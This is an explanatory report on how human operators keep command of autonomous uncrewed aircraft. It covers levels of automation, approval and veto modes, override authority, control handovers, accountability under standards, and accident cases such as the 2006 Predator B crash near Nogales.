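# Human command of autonomous uncrewed aircraft: operator interfaces, standards and assurance

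## What it means to command an uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Most now have enough automation to hold steady and follow a route without anyone steering, but a person is still in charge of the flight. That person has command authority, which is the recognised right to direct, approve, stop or change what the aircraft does, together with responsibility for doing so. A pilot in a cockpit exercises this authority with hands on the controls and a view out of the window, while the operator of an uncrewed aircraft relies on a screen, a data link and software. A fault in any of these can leave the operator with the authority but unable to use it.

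### The parts of the system

Under US law, an aircraft is uncrewed if no one can intervene directly in its operation from within it or on it. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms*, which collects the definitions that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was using around 2016, defines an "unmanned aircraft system" as the aircraft and everything needed to fly it safely from elsewhere.

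The aircraft carries a flight computer, navigation sensors and usually a payload, such as a camera or a parcel. People monitor and command it through the equipment and software of a control station, which may be a handset, a desk with several screens, or a console aboard a ship or another aircraft. The command and control link, or C2 link, carries commands to the aircraft and sends back its position, condition and sensor data. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the link in a 2023 working paper as a logical connection, whatever physical means carry it, so a direct radio signal and a satellite relay both count.

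When the FAA wrote its rules for small drones, it decided that even an aircraft with its whole flight programmed in advance needs a control link. The remote pilot still has to avoid collisions and give way to other aircraft, and so must be able to take direct command. A lost link occurs when commands can no longer reach the aircraft or its data can no longer reach the control station. The aircraft then follows instructions loaded beforehand, such as flying home or landing. If it has no such instructions or does not carry them out, the FAA calls the event a flyaway.

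In this report, the operator is the person who supervises the aircraft. A remote pilot is an operator who holds the legal role of pilot. Under the FAA's small-drone rules, the "remote pilot in command" has final authority over the flight and final responsibility for its safety. Others may share the work, such as a visual observer who watches the sky or a crew member who runs the camera. The operating organisation is the company or agency legally responsible for the flights, and regulators tend to call it "the operator". For international flights, ICAO has separate provisions for the organisation's certificate, the remote pilot's licence, the airworthiness of the aircraft and the C2 link.

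### Three nested loops

Control engineers describe flying as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a person or a machine measures the current state, compares it with a target, makes a correction and measures again. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) arranges the work of flying an uncrewed aircraft into three such loops, one inside another.

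The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight by controlling its attitude (pitch, roll and yaw). The navigation loop around it gets the aircraft to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of forbidden airspace. In the outermost loop, the mission loop, someone watches the sensor data and decides what the flight should do next. Each loop sets the target for the one inside it. A decision to look at a particular pier becomes a waypoint, then a heading, then an angle of bank, and finally a movement of the control surfaces. An operator who enters the waypoint and leaves the rest to the onboard computer has what the FAA calls indirect control.

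A failure in an inner control loop spreads to the loops outside it. If attitude control fails, navigation and the mission fail too, but an aircraft on a pointless mission can still fly normally. An operator who flies by hand must therefore attend to the inner loop first and divide any remaining attention between the route and the mission. Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military aircraft with a crew of two, as cases in which this prioritization failed.

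Automation reduces the operator's workload starting with the innermost control loop. When an autopilot controls attitude, the operator sets waypoints instead of steering. When route-planning software sets the waypoints, the operator decides what the flight is for. Researchers call this supervisory control, in which a computer does the continuous work and a person instructs it from time to time and watches the results. Finer scales of automation divide the range between manual and automatic into as many as ten levels. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues thought that automation generally could not supply the judgement needed in the mission loop. Software can now do some of that work, such as picking out boats and people in live video.

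Their diagram has one more loop, for monitoring the health of the aircraft's systems, drawn with a dashed line because people rarely attend to it. An operator absorbed in a camera picture gives little thought to battery charge or engine temperature. Automation takes the operator out of the inner loops, whose failure brings the aircraft down, but the operator has to take them over again at short notice when the automation fails.

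### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve a specified action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene, perhaps because no one is watching or the action is over too quickly. Cummings and colleagues use two older terms, "management by consent" for approval beforehand and "management by exception" for a chance to veto.

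People often apply the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to a whole aircraft, which causes confusion because one flight can combine all three. In a typical hypothetical delivery, a small aircraft carries medicine from a pharmacy to a house some kilometres away. The remote pilot is in the loop for the launch, checking the weather and proposed route before approving it. The pilot is on the loop for navigation, watching on a map as the aircraft follows the route by itself, ready to order it to hold, divert or return. Few people would want a human involved in controlling the aircraft's attitude, because the flight computer corrects for each gust in a fraction of a second. No one approves or could veto those corrections, so the pilot is out of the loop for attitude.

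A coastguard surveillance flight might divide the work differently. Software marks a boat in the video and proposes to follow it, but the aircraft keeps to its search pattern until the operator agrees. If the weather worsens, the software announces a new route and adopts it unless the operator rejects it within thirty seconds. If the satellite link then drops, the aircraft follows its lost-link instructions and the operator can no longer alter anything. For navigation, the operator has moved from on the loop to out of the loop. Whoever wrote the lost-link instructions decided on that change in advance.

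### Meaningful human control

The loop phrases describe who acts and in what order, but not whether the person's role is significant. Debate over that question began with weapons. A 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence described an aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step and could be lawful. Ministers meanwhile assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

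The British campaign group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the assurance needed more detail, because even a fully autonomous weapon has someone who sets the parameters of its mission, so some human control is always present. The group asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks and set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

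*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) studied weapons already in use and argued that control depends on tested weapons and trained operators as well as informed, conscious decisions. As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, it became less clear what was being controlled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, listed readings that applied the control to weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks, and urged people to specify which they meant. The same advice applies to delivery drones, because "control of the aircraft", like "human in the loop", is too coarse to specify what the person controls.

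The most developed philosophical account of human control is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

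Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. This means the behaviour would have changed to match if those reasons or facts had been different. Their illustration is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A delivery aircraft could fail in the same way after lowering a hundred parcels safely onto empty lawns. Those deliveries do not show whether it would have held back with a child on the grass.

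Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any ill will when the programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. Responsibility can also trace back in time, as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. They apply this idea to pilots who rely on an automatic collision avoidance system. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

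Control can therefore be meaningful even when no one is present at the moment of action. The person who wrote the coastguard aircraft's lost-link instructions may exercise such control, provided the instructions suit the conditions and that person understood them. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons reject this for attacks, and insist that a human decide on each one close to the time it happens. Control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully is in control of it.

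Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their account leaves a good deal open. It does not specify whose reasons the system must track. On a delivery flight, the customer, the operating organisation, the regulator and the people underneath all have reasons, and these can conflict. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that the term has spread to many fields besides weapons, and aims to make the account easier for designers to apply. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* reports no consensus on the threshold a system must reach.

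### Four practical questions

An engineer or an inspector needs something easier to check. For one function on one flight, much of the matter comes down to four questions:

- Does the operator know what is happening?
- Does the operator have a real choice?
- Does the operator have time to act?
- Do the operator's commands take effect?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the right to intervene has no practical value. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is an example from outside uncrewed aviation. In the Iraq war it operated by exception, meaning that it fired unless its crew vetoed the engagement within about fifteen seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the crews had too little training in a very complex system. There was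 formally a human on the loop, and a veto would presumably have worked, but the crews could not tell what was happening and had very little time to find out.

A human who must approve each action before it happens is in the loop, but may still have no real choice. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, and so has control in name only. The coastguard operator who has no way to examine the picture more closely, and therefore approves every boat the software marks, is in much the same position.

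None of Article 36's three requirements covers whether commands take effect, though this question arises on every flight of an aircraft controlled over a data link. After the satellite link drops, the coastguard operator may understand the situation perfectly, have a better route in mind and have ten minutes to act, and still have no control over the aircraft. The four questions concern only the operator, so good answers to all four do not establish that the designers understood what they built. Tracing therefore remains a separate matter.

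### Rules, standards and evidence

Claims that an operator has control rest on documents with very different legal force. Some are laws or regulations, which bind those they cover. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), which created Part 107, forbids anyone to act as remote pilot in command of more than one small uncrewed aircraft at a time without a waiver. Others are proposed rules that are not yet binding, such as the FAA's August 2025 proposal for Part 108, which covers routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its statutory deadline.

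A standard is an agreed technical specification, usually from an industry body, and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. For example, ASTM International's F3411 specifies how drones broadcast their identity and position. ICAO, however, uses "standards" to mean obligations that member states must either meet or formally declare a departure from. Its standards for the international operation of remotely piloted aircraft became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*.

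A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for meeting a rule. The FAA's remote identification rule, Part 89, specifies what a drone must broadcast but leaves much of the engineering to industry. In 2022 the FAA accepted ASTM F3586, which builds on ASTM F3411, as one means of compliance, with some FAA additions. Manufacturers may propose others.

Assurance evidence, such as test reports, analyses, simulator trials and flight records, concerns a particular product or operation. A company that wants a waiver from the one-aircraft limit in Part 107 must show the FAA that its operation would be safe. Trials in which its own pilots supervised several aircraft while testers introduced faults would be evidence of that. A test report showing that the same aircraft meet F3411 would be evidence only that they broadcast their identity and position correctly, not that a pilot could stop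 one in time.

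## How authority is divided between operator and aircraft

Function allocation means deciding which tasks a person should do and which a machine should do. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts approached this problem for air traffic control by listing what people do better and what machines do better, so that a designer could assign each task accordingly. The MIT engineer Tom Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, considers the list obsolete because modern sensors and computers outperform people at many of the things Fitts thought people did best. Fitts's method also assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine, whereas on an uncrewed flight the operator and the aircraft share most of the important tasks.

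### Ten levels and four stages

Sharing of this kind had already come up with remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked the possible arrangements on a ten-level scale. Later authors shortened the wording, and the levels now usually run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
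2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
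10. The computer chooses and acts, and ignores the person.

The important boundary for command authority is between levels 5 and 6, where the person moves from in the loop to on the loop. But the scale ranks several different things together. Levels 2 to 4 describe how much of the choosing the computer does, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the computer reports afterwards.

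Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated automation separately at four stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting). On the coastguard flight described earlier, the camera sweeps the sea and software picks out boats, so automation is high at the first two stages. The operator decides whether to follow a boat. Once the operator agrees, the aircraft does all the flying, so automation is high again at the fourth stage. A single rating for the whole flight, such as "level 5", would hide most of these differences.

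Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to guide design decisions. A designer picks a level of automation for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skills and readiness to question the machine. The designer then weighs how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. They stressed that automating some tasks also changes the work left to the operator.

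Critics object that levels of automation don't describe much of how people and machines coordinate. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, draw on twenty years of simulator studies in process control, including nuclear plants. Designers there had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that represents the rest, and whether one crew member should handle the exchanges or the whole crew should be able to follow them. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels. They also cite an FAA working group which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations do not fit a single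 scale from less to more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation predict how well people perform. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. This was named the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Only four of the experiments used anyone other than students, and the pattern largely disappeared in those four. In one of them, on choosing routes for uncrewed aircraft, routine performance was worse with more automation.

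In their 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis had few data from professionals at work. But they objected to a later experiment in which Jamieson and Skraaning tested nuclear plant operators and found no such trade-off, because the failure was a stuck valve in the plant while the automated procedures kept working, and because the experiment did not measure routine performance. They left open whether the trade-off holds in complex real work. Sheridan has come to doubt that function allocation can become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error.

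The scales are still a convenient shorthand for a single function, but they leave out the procedure between operator and machine, which sets who has to respond, by when, and what happens if no one does.

### Approval and veto

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation, classified automation by the roles of person and machine. Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, applied his seven "management modes" to uncrewed aircraft. At one end of the range, the operator physically controls the aircraft. At the other end, the machine follows its designers' instructions and the operator may be unable to intervene. In the middle is management by delegation, in which the operator gives specific instructions and the automation follows them if it can. Management by consent corresponds to a human in the loop, and management by exception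 corresponds to a human on the loop.

Suppose the coastguard aircraft is flying its search pattern when its software detects a storm across the next leg. The software works out a detour to the south that adds nine minutes and skips part of the search area.

Under management by consent, the aircraft sends the proposal to the control station and stays on its current route. The station shows both routes, the reason for the change and the fuel that would remain. The operator checks the detour against information the software may lack, such as a report of a missing dinghy in the area the detour would skip. If the operator approves, the station sends the approval to the aircraft, which adopts the new route and reports the change. The operator then checks that the new track matches the proposal.

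Under management by exception, the aircraft sends the same proposal with a thirty-second countdown, then turns south unless the operator vetoes it before the countdown ends.

| What the operator does | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Aircraft takes the detour | Aircraft takes the detour |
| Refuses | Aircraft stays on its route | Aircraft stays on its route |
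| Says nothing | Aircraft stays on its route, towards the storm | Aircraft takes the detour when the countdown ends |
| Answers, but the link has failed | Aircraft stays on its route until its lost-link instructions begin | Aircraft takes the detour, unless the countdown depends on a working link |

The two modes differ only when no answer reaches the aircraft. An operator may be silent because they are content with the plan, still thinking, busy with another alarm or away from the desk, and the aircraft cannot distinguish these cases. The designer therefore has to judge which default would do less harm. The detour is the better default if the storm is dangerous and the search is routine, but it may be the worse one if a dinghy is missing in the skipped area. Approval of weapon release requires the same judgement, with far higher stakes.

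Designers can soften either default. A consent system might put the aircraft into a holding pattern before it reaches the storm. Because the hold starts without approval, that part of the flight runs by exception. An exception system might start its countdown only after the control station acknowledges the message. The acknowledgement proves that the message reached the station, but not that the operator read it. Link delays also use up part of the thirty seconds.

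Olson and Wuennenberg describe a stronger form of exception, in which the aircraft acts first and the operator can intervene afterwards. This is closer to level 7 than to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Reversing a turn takes longer than vetoing it, and by then the aircraft may have left the airspace it had permission to use. Olson and Wuennenberg think this arrangement may demand more of the operator overall, even though the operator no longer has to approve each action. The operator has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, work out why, and have some means of stopping it.

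Consent can fail even when the operator answers in time. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction's goals could not both be met; in others, the aircraft's automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately, and were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected.

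A detour that also includes a climb could catch out the coastguard operator in the same way. The new route looks sensible on a flat map, so the operator could approve it without considering the change in altitude. Olson and Sarter attributed the pilots' difficulty to poor feedback from the automation and trouble predicting its next action. Their experiment shows that a record of approval is weak evidence of an informed decision. It does not show that management by exception would have worked better, because the subjects flew airliners and worked only under management by consent.

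### When operator and aircraft disagree

Olson and Wuennenberg distinguish automation's autonomy, which is its ability to act without human input, from its authority, which is its ability to make control inputs that the human cannot override. An autopilot that holds altitude until the operator switches it off has autonomy but little authority in this sense.

The simplest way to settle a disagreement between operator and aircraft is to let the operator always win, but this can be hard to build into an aircraft whose operator has no direct link to the control surfaces. On Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance aircraft, the onboard computer has full authority over the flying controls. The ground crew control the aircraft only by sending commands to that computer, according to the UK Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016). On such an aircraft, an override must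 also go through the computer.

Watchkeeper crews could use a "master override" to continue an automatic landing that the software would otherwise have abandoned. In October 2014 a crew at West Wales Airport used it to try to land an aircraft before a storm arrived. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the system registered a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, and pitched it nose-down into the ground. A second aircraft crashed in very similar circumstances at Boscombe Down in November 2015. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the crew selected the override after two failed landing attempts, and that the aircraft hit the runway 35 degrees nose-down.

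In both cases the override worked roughly as its name suggests, and the landing went ahead. But it removed a safeguard without giving the crews any more direct control. The computer still controlled everything else, including deciding whether the wheels were on the ground. Two more Watchkeepers crashed in 2017. Janes reported that the former head of the Defence Safety Authority then criticised both the manufacturer, Thales, and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for leaving its crews with disproportionate complexity. Operators can hardly judge when to use an override if the people who supplied it do not fully understand the system.

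Flight-envelope protection can override the operator. The software limits or refuses any command that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. If the coastguard operator orders a turn too tight for the aircraft's speed, the aircraft makes a wider one. The operator loses little as long as the control station shows that the software has limited the turn. Otherwise, the operator may mistake the wide turn for a fault or the effect of strong wind and command an even tighter one.

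Automatic collision avoidance goes further by starting a manoeuvre that no one requested. In the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), US Navy official Marcie Langelier described plans to fit the Triton, a large maritime patrol aircraft, with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system has to be on board and automatic because two aircraft can close on each other so fast that communication and processing delays leave no time to consult the ground. The operator must then learn as soon as possible about the manoeuvre and how far the aircraft has strayed from its planned flight. Langelier also described a capability to intervene and cancel, and said that designers needed to settle when a pilot or controller on the ground should be able to override the system and how control should return to normal afterwards.

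The best argument for giving the aircraft final authority is the lack of time. A collision may be seconds away, and the control link adds delay or fails altogether. The operator also has a narrower view than a pilot in a cockpit, and sometimes lacks the controls needed to avoid a collision. Olson and Wuennenberg noted that Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft, offered only limited manual control. They reasoned that if an operator cannot change the rate of climb or descent to avoid a collision, the aircraft may need an automatic system that can.

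One argument against giving the aircraft more authority is that it acts on its sensor readings, which may be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The pilots on board both aircraft tried to counteract the software but failed. Better sensors would reduce this risk but would not help in situations the designers did not anticipate. At the National Academies workshop, Bill Kaliardos of the FAA doubted that full automation was feasible in the foreseeable future, because people lack the experience to automate responses to unknown circumstances.

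Neither argument settles how to divide authority for a whole aircraft. Collision avoidance suits a machine because there is little time, the aim is narrow and the operator usually has little to add. The storm detour leaves time to think, and the operator may know about the dinghy. A manufacturer can also limit the damage from a faulty function with run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor switches to a trusted backup. But someone still has to decide when the monitor may overrule the operator.

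### Handing over an aircraft

Command also passes between people, for example when a long flight outlasts a shift, or when a crew near the runway handles the take-off and a distant crew takes over for the mission. At a shift change, the operator changes but the control station stays the same. If a console fails, the same operator may move to another one. In a full handover, the operator and the station change at once, usually along with the data link, and each change can go wrong separately.

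Before a handover between stations, the receiving station needs a working two-way link and software compatible with the aircraft. The receiving operator needs to know the aircraft's position, fuel, faults, air traffic clearance and next planned action. The lost-link instructions need particular attention because a route home that suited the first station may be useless to the second. The two operators then agree aloud when to transfer control, typically with one offering it and the other accepting. The old operator stays ready to take back control until the new one has sent a harmless command and seen the aircraft respond. Air traffic control also needs to know which operator to call.

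When control moves from one console to another, the new console's settings have to match what the aircraft is already doing. In April 2006 a Predator B of US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console locked up and the pilot switched control to the camera operator's console beside it. The correct person had command throughout, but the switch stopped the engine because a lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off fuel when that console controls the flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for switching consoles.

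Agreement between the operators does not guarantee that exactly one of them has control. Any message in the exchange can fail, including the final acknowledgement, so each station may be unsure whether the other has received the last message. Adding another acknowledgement does not remove the doubt, because that message can fail too. A practical solution is to have the aircraft determine which station has control. It accepts commands from one station at a time, stays with the old station until it has received a complete and valid transfer, and continually reports which station it is obeying. This prevents both operators from steering at once, though for a few seconds both may be uncertain which of them is in control.

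Operators can hand over control of part of the system without handing over the rest. A ship's crew might steer the camera while a pilot ashore keeps command of the flight. Control can also pass between a person and the automation. If the operator has delegated collision avoidance, Olson and Wuennenberg want the display to show that the automation is responsible for it and to warn when the automation can no longer perform it. Without that warning, the operator could keep relying on the automation after it has lost the ability to avoid collisions.

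### Decisions that move to the manufacturer

A designer who gives software final authority, or sets what happens if the operator does not respond, makes an operational decision long before the flight. AC377, a committee on autonomy in aviation at the standards body ASTM International, analysed the consequences in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* (Blanks, Cook and colleagues, 2023), a non-binding white paper rather than a standard.

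In the traditional division of work, a manufacturer designs an aircraft and obtains approval for it, with stated limitations. The operating organisation decides when, where and how to fly within those limits, writes procedures and trains its staff. Pilots and dispatchers then apply the procedures to each flight. In US law, the power to start, conduct and end a flight is called operational control, and it belongs to the operating organisation. With more automation, the manufacturer's software makes some of the decisions that pilots and dispatchers used to make, from planning a flight to handling a failure.

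Blanks and colleagues use three definitions from ASTM's *Regulatory Barriers to Autonomy in Aviation* (2022), an earlier study of the general US flight rules. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility is the duty to see an assigned task through, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what was done. If the coastguard aircraft adopts its own detour, its software has the authority to change the route and the responsibility for flying it. But if the detour takes the aircraft into closed airspace, the software cannot meaningfully be held accountable.

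Blanks and colleagues conclude that only people and their organisations can be accountable, and that under today's rules accountability would logically remain with the operating organisation, which chooses, configures and runs the automation. They compare it to an airline that sends an engine to an outside repair shop and must still ensure that the work was done properly. The comparison is imperfect because an airline can inspect a repaired engine against a known specification, while the buyer of route-planning software may have no way to see how it weighs the danger of a storm against the value of a search. Blanks and colleagues largely accept this, writing that to be accountable, the operating organisation needs ways to oversee the automation, some insight into how it makes decisions, and the ability to configure it to follow the organisation's own procedures. The manufacturer has to state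 the limits of what the automation can do.

Accountability depends on this information. If the manufacturer withholds it, the operating organisation answers for decisions it could neither predict nor change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing requirement is meant to prevent such gaps. Some drone companies both build and fly their aircraft, so the boundary between manufacturer and operator lies between two of their own departments. The boundary matters more when a small company buys a finished system from another company.

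Emergencies are harder to fit into this scheme. Under the general US flight rules, only the pilot in command, not the operating organisation, may break a rule to deal with an emergency in flight. Suppose an aircraft with a failing engine can reach a safe landing site only by crossing closed airspace. A pilot who understands the situation can order it across. If the link is down, whether it crosses depends on instructions that someone wrote earlier. Blanks and colleagues suggest that regulators might approve such actions in advance as part of the operating organisation's procedures, which would give the organisation authority over them before the flight, though not at the moment of decision. They leave open whether a pilot can exercise command by configuring the response beforehand, and whether software should ever choose to break a rule.

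One proposal draws a clearer line between control authority, which covers flying the aircraft, and command authority, which includes decisions such as departing from the rules. Automation could then take over all the flying while a person keeps command. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency drew a similar line in a 2023 opinion, stating that "a human is always in command". The distinction helps to assign legal roles, but it does not ensure that the person in command has the time or information to use that authority.

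The shift also affects how organisations keep flights safe. Traditionally, testing and analysis make the aircraft's design safe, while procedures, training and experience make its operation safe. If a near miss exposes a bad diversion procedure, an airline can issue a new one to its pilots. When the procedure is software, the operating organisation may have to wait for the manufacturer to write, test and distribute an update, and the aircraft may keep following the old procedure in the meantime. Blanks and colleagues ask how such changes could reach the aircraft quickly, and recommend standards for the boundary between manufacturer and operating organisation.

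AC377 returned to the subject in May 2025 with a white paper on airworthiness rules that mention a "pilot" or "flightcrew". Unmanned Airspace's *ASTM releases white paper on safety intent and drone airworthiness* summarises its position that an aircraft can meet the safety purpose of such a rule whether a person or an automated system performs the function. The white paper covers aircraft design but not operating rules or personnel certification. An aircraft could therefore meet every design requirement that mentions a pilot even if no one has decided who may order it across closed airspace in an emergency.

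## What the control station must show and let the operator do

A Predator B crashed near Nogales in April 2006 after a misplaced lever cut off its fuel when control moved from one console to another. Investigators found nothing wrong with the engine. An instructor noticed the lever too late to regain contact with the aircraft.

### One lever with two functions

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in its *Brief of Accident* (2007) on the crash that the control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who ran the camera. Each had a "condition lever". On the console controlling the aircraft, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, moving it to the middle closed the valve, and pulling it back both closed the valve and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever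 adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris.

Soon after 3 a.m. the pilot's screen went blank and came back with frozen data. A technician told the pilot to switch consoles, and the Border Patrol agent left the camera seat. The checklist for switching required a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back, and matching lever positions on both consoles. The pilot did not use the checklist and later described being in a hurry. Control passed to the camera console at 3:32:57 with that console's condition lever in the middle position, and the fuel valve closed.

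An engine-out warning appeared four seconds later on a lower screen. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to US Customs and Border Protection, explains why the warning did not help. The screen could highlight several warnings at once without ranking them. The upper display showed no engine data, because camera operators do not use that data. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician assumed it meant a lost satellite link.

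The pilot saw that the aircraft was not holding altitude and suspected that the second console had frozen too. The technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which called for a climb to 15,000 feet. With its engine stopped, it instead glided down until it lost the line of sight its main radio link needed. The aircraft had already shut down its backup satellite link to save battery power. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one.

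The second console had worked throughout. Data from the aircraft kept arriving for two minutes after the engine-out warning, and the NTSB concluded that a pilot who diagnosed the failure quickly should have been able to restart the engine. The engine could normally restart itself in flight, but not with the lever in the shutdown position.

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, whose presence was a condition of letting this pilot fly. It did not mention the lever or the displays there, but it addressed them in the first two recommendations in the letter, which called for changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and for clear alerts ranked by urgency.

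A separate control for the fuel valve could have prevented the shutdown, as could an interlock that blocked the transfer while the two consoles' levers were set differently. The NTSB knew of a proposal for such an interlock but could not assess it, because the agency and the manufacturer, General Atomics, had not released the details. An interlock should compare the new console's levers with the settings the aircraft last reported, since the old console may be frozen. It also needs an override, or a pilot with only one working console might be unable to take control. Another solution, which control engineers call bumpless transfer, keeps the existing setting until the new operator deliberately changes it.

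Three further features would have helped the pilot recover: a camera console that switched to a flight display as soon as it took control, a distinctive alarm for engine failure, and a fault message showing which console was frozen.

A checklist was a weak defence against a fault this common. The NTSB's brief reports 16 lockups since the previous December and the letter reports nine in three months, a rate of one every eight to ten days. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator, which had no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. The training records showed no specific practice in switching consoles. There had also been a warning in July 2004, when the engine of a similar aircraft flying for the US Coast Guard stopped after a switch between operating positions. That crew managed to restart it.

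### What accident surveys can and cannot show

Qaisar Waraich (2013), in *Heterogeneous Design Approach for Ground Control Stations to Marginalize Human Factors Mishaps*, attributed from 50% to "up to 69%" of uncrewed aircraft accidents to human factors. The 69% figure is widely repeated without the rest of the range. *A10*, an FAA-funded report on control station ergonomics by Babski-Reeves, Burch and colleagues (2017), cites work by Waraich and gives 69% as the share "attributed to human factors issues".

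Waraich took the figure from a 2004 study by Rogers and colleagues, who sorted accidents by "human-system issues". Waraich reports that 69% of the accidents involved at least one such issue, which does not mean that the issue caused the accident. Only 16% of those accidents, or about 11% of the total, involved the physical ergonomics of the control station. Waraich does not give the number of accidents, their dates or the types of aircraft, so the 69% is a poor basis for a general rate.

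Other figures have also been misreported. Waraich's summary says that 25% of the human-factors accidents came from control station ergonomics, but that percentage comes from another study, in which the human-factors share was 60%. Waraich also attributes a human-factors share of 61% to an Army study by Manning and colleagues. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reports that Manning's team found human error in 18 of 56 accidents, or 32%. The 61% was the proportion of those 18 accidents that involved "unsafe acts" by individuals.

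Williams, who worked for the FAA, thought the control stations of different aircraft varied too much to justify one overall percentage, so counted each aircraft type separately.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Most common human-factors issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing errors by a pilot beside the runway |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | None stood out |
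| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing errors |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | Errors in following procedures |
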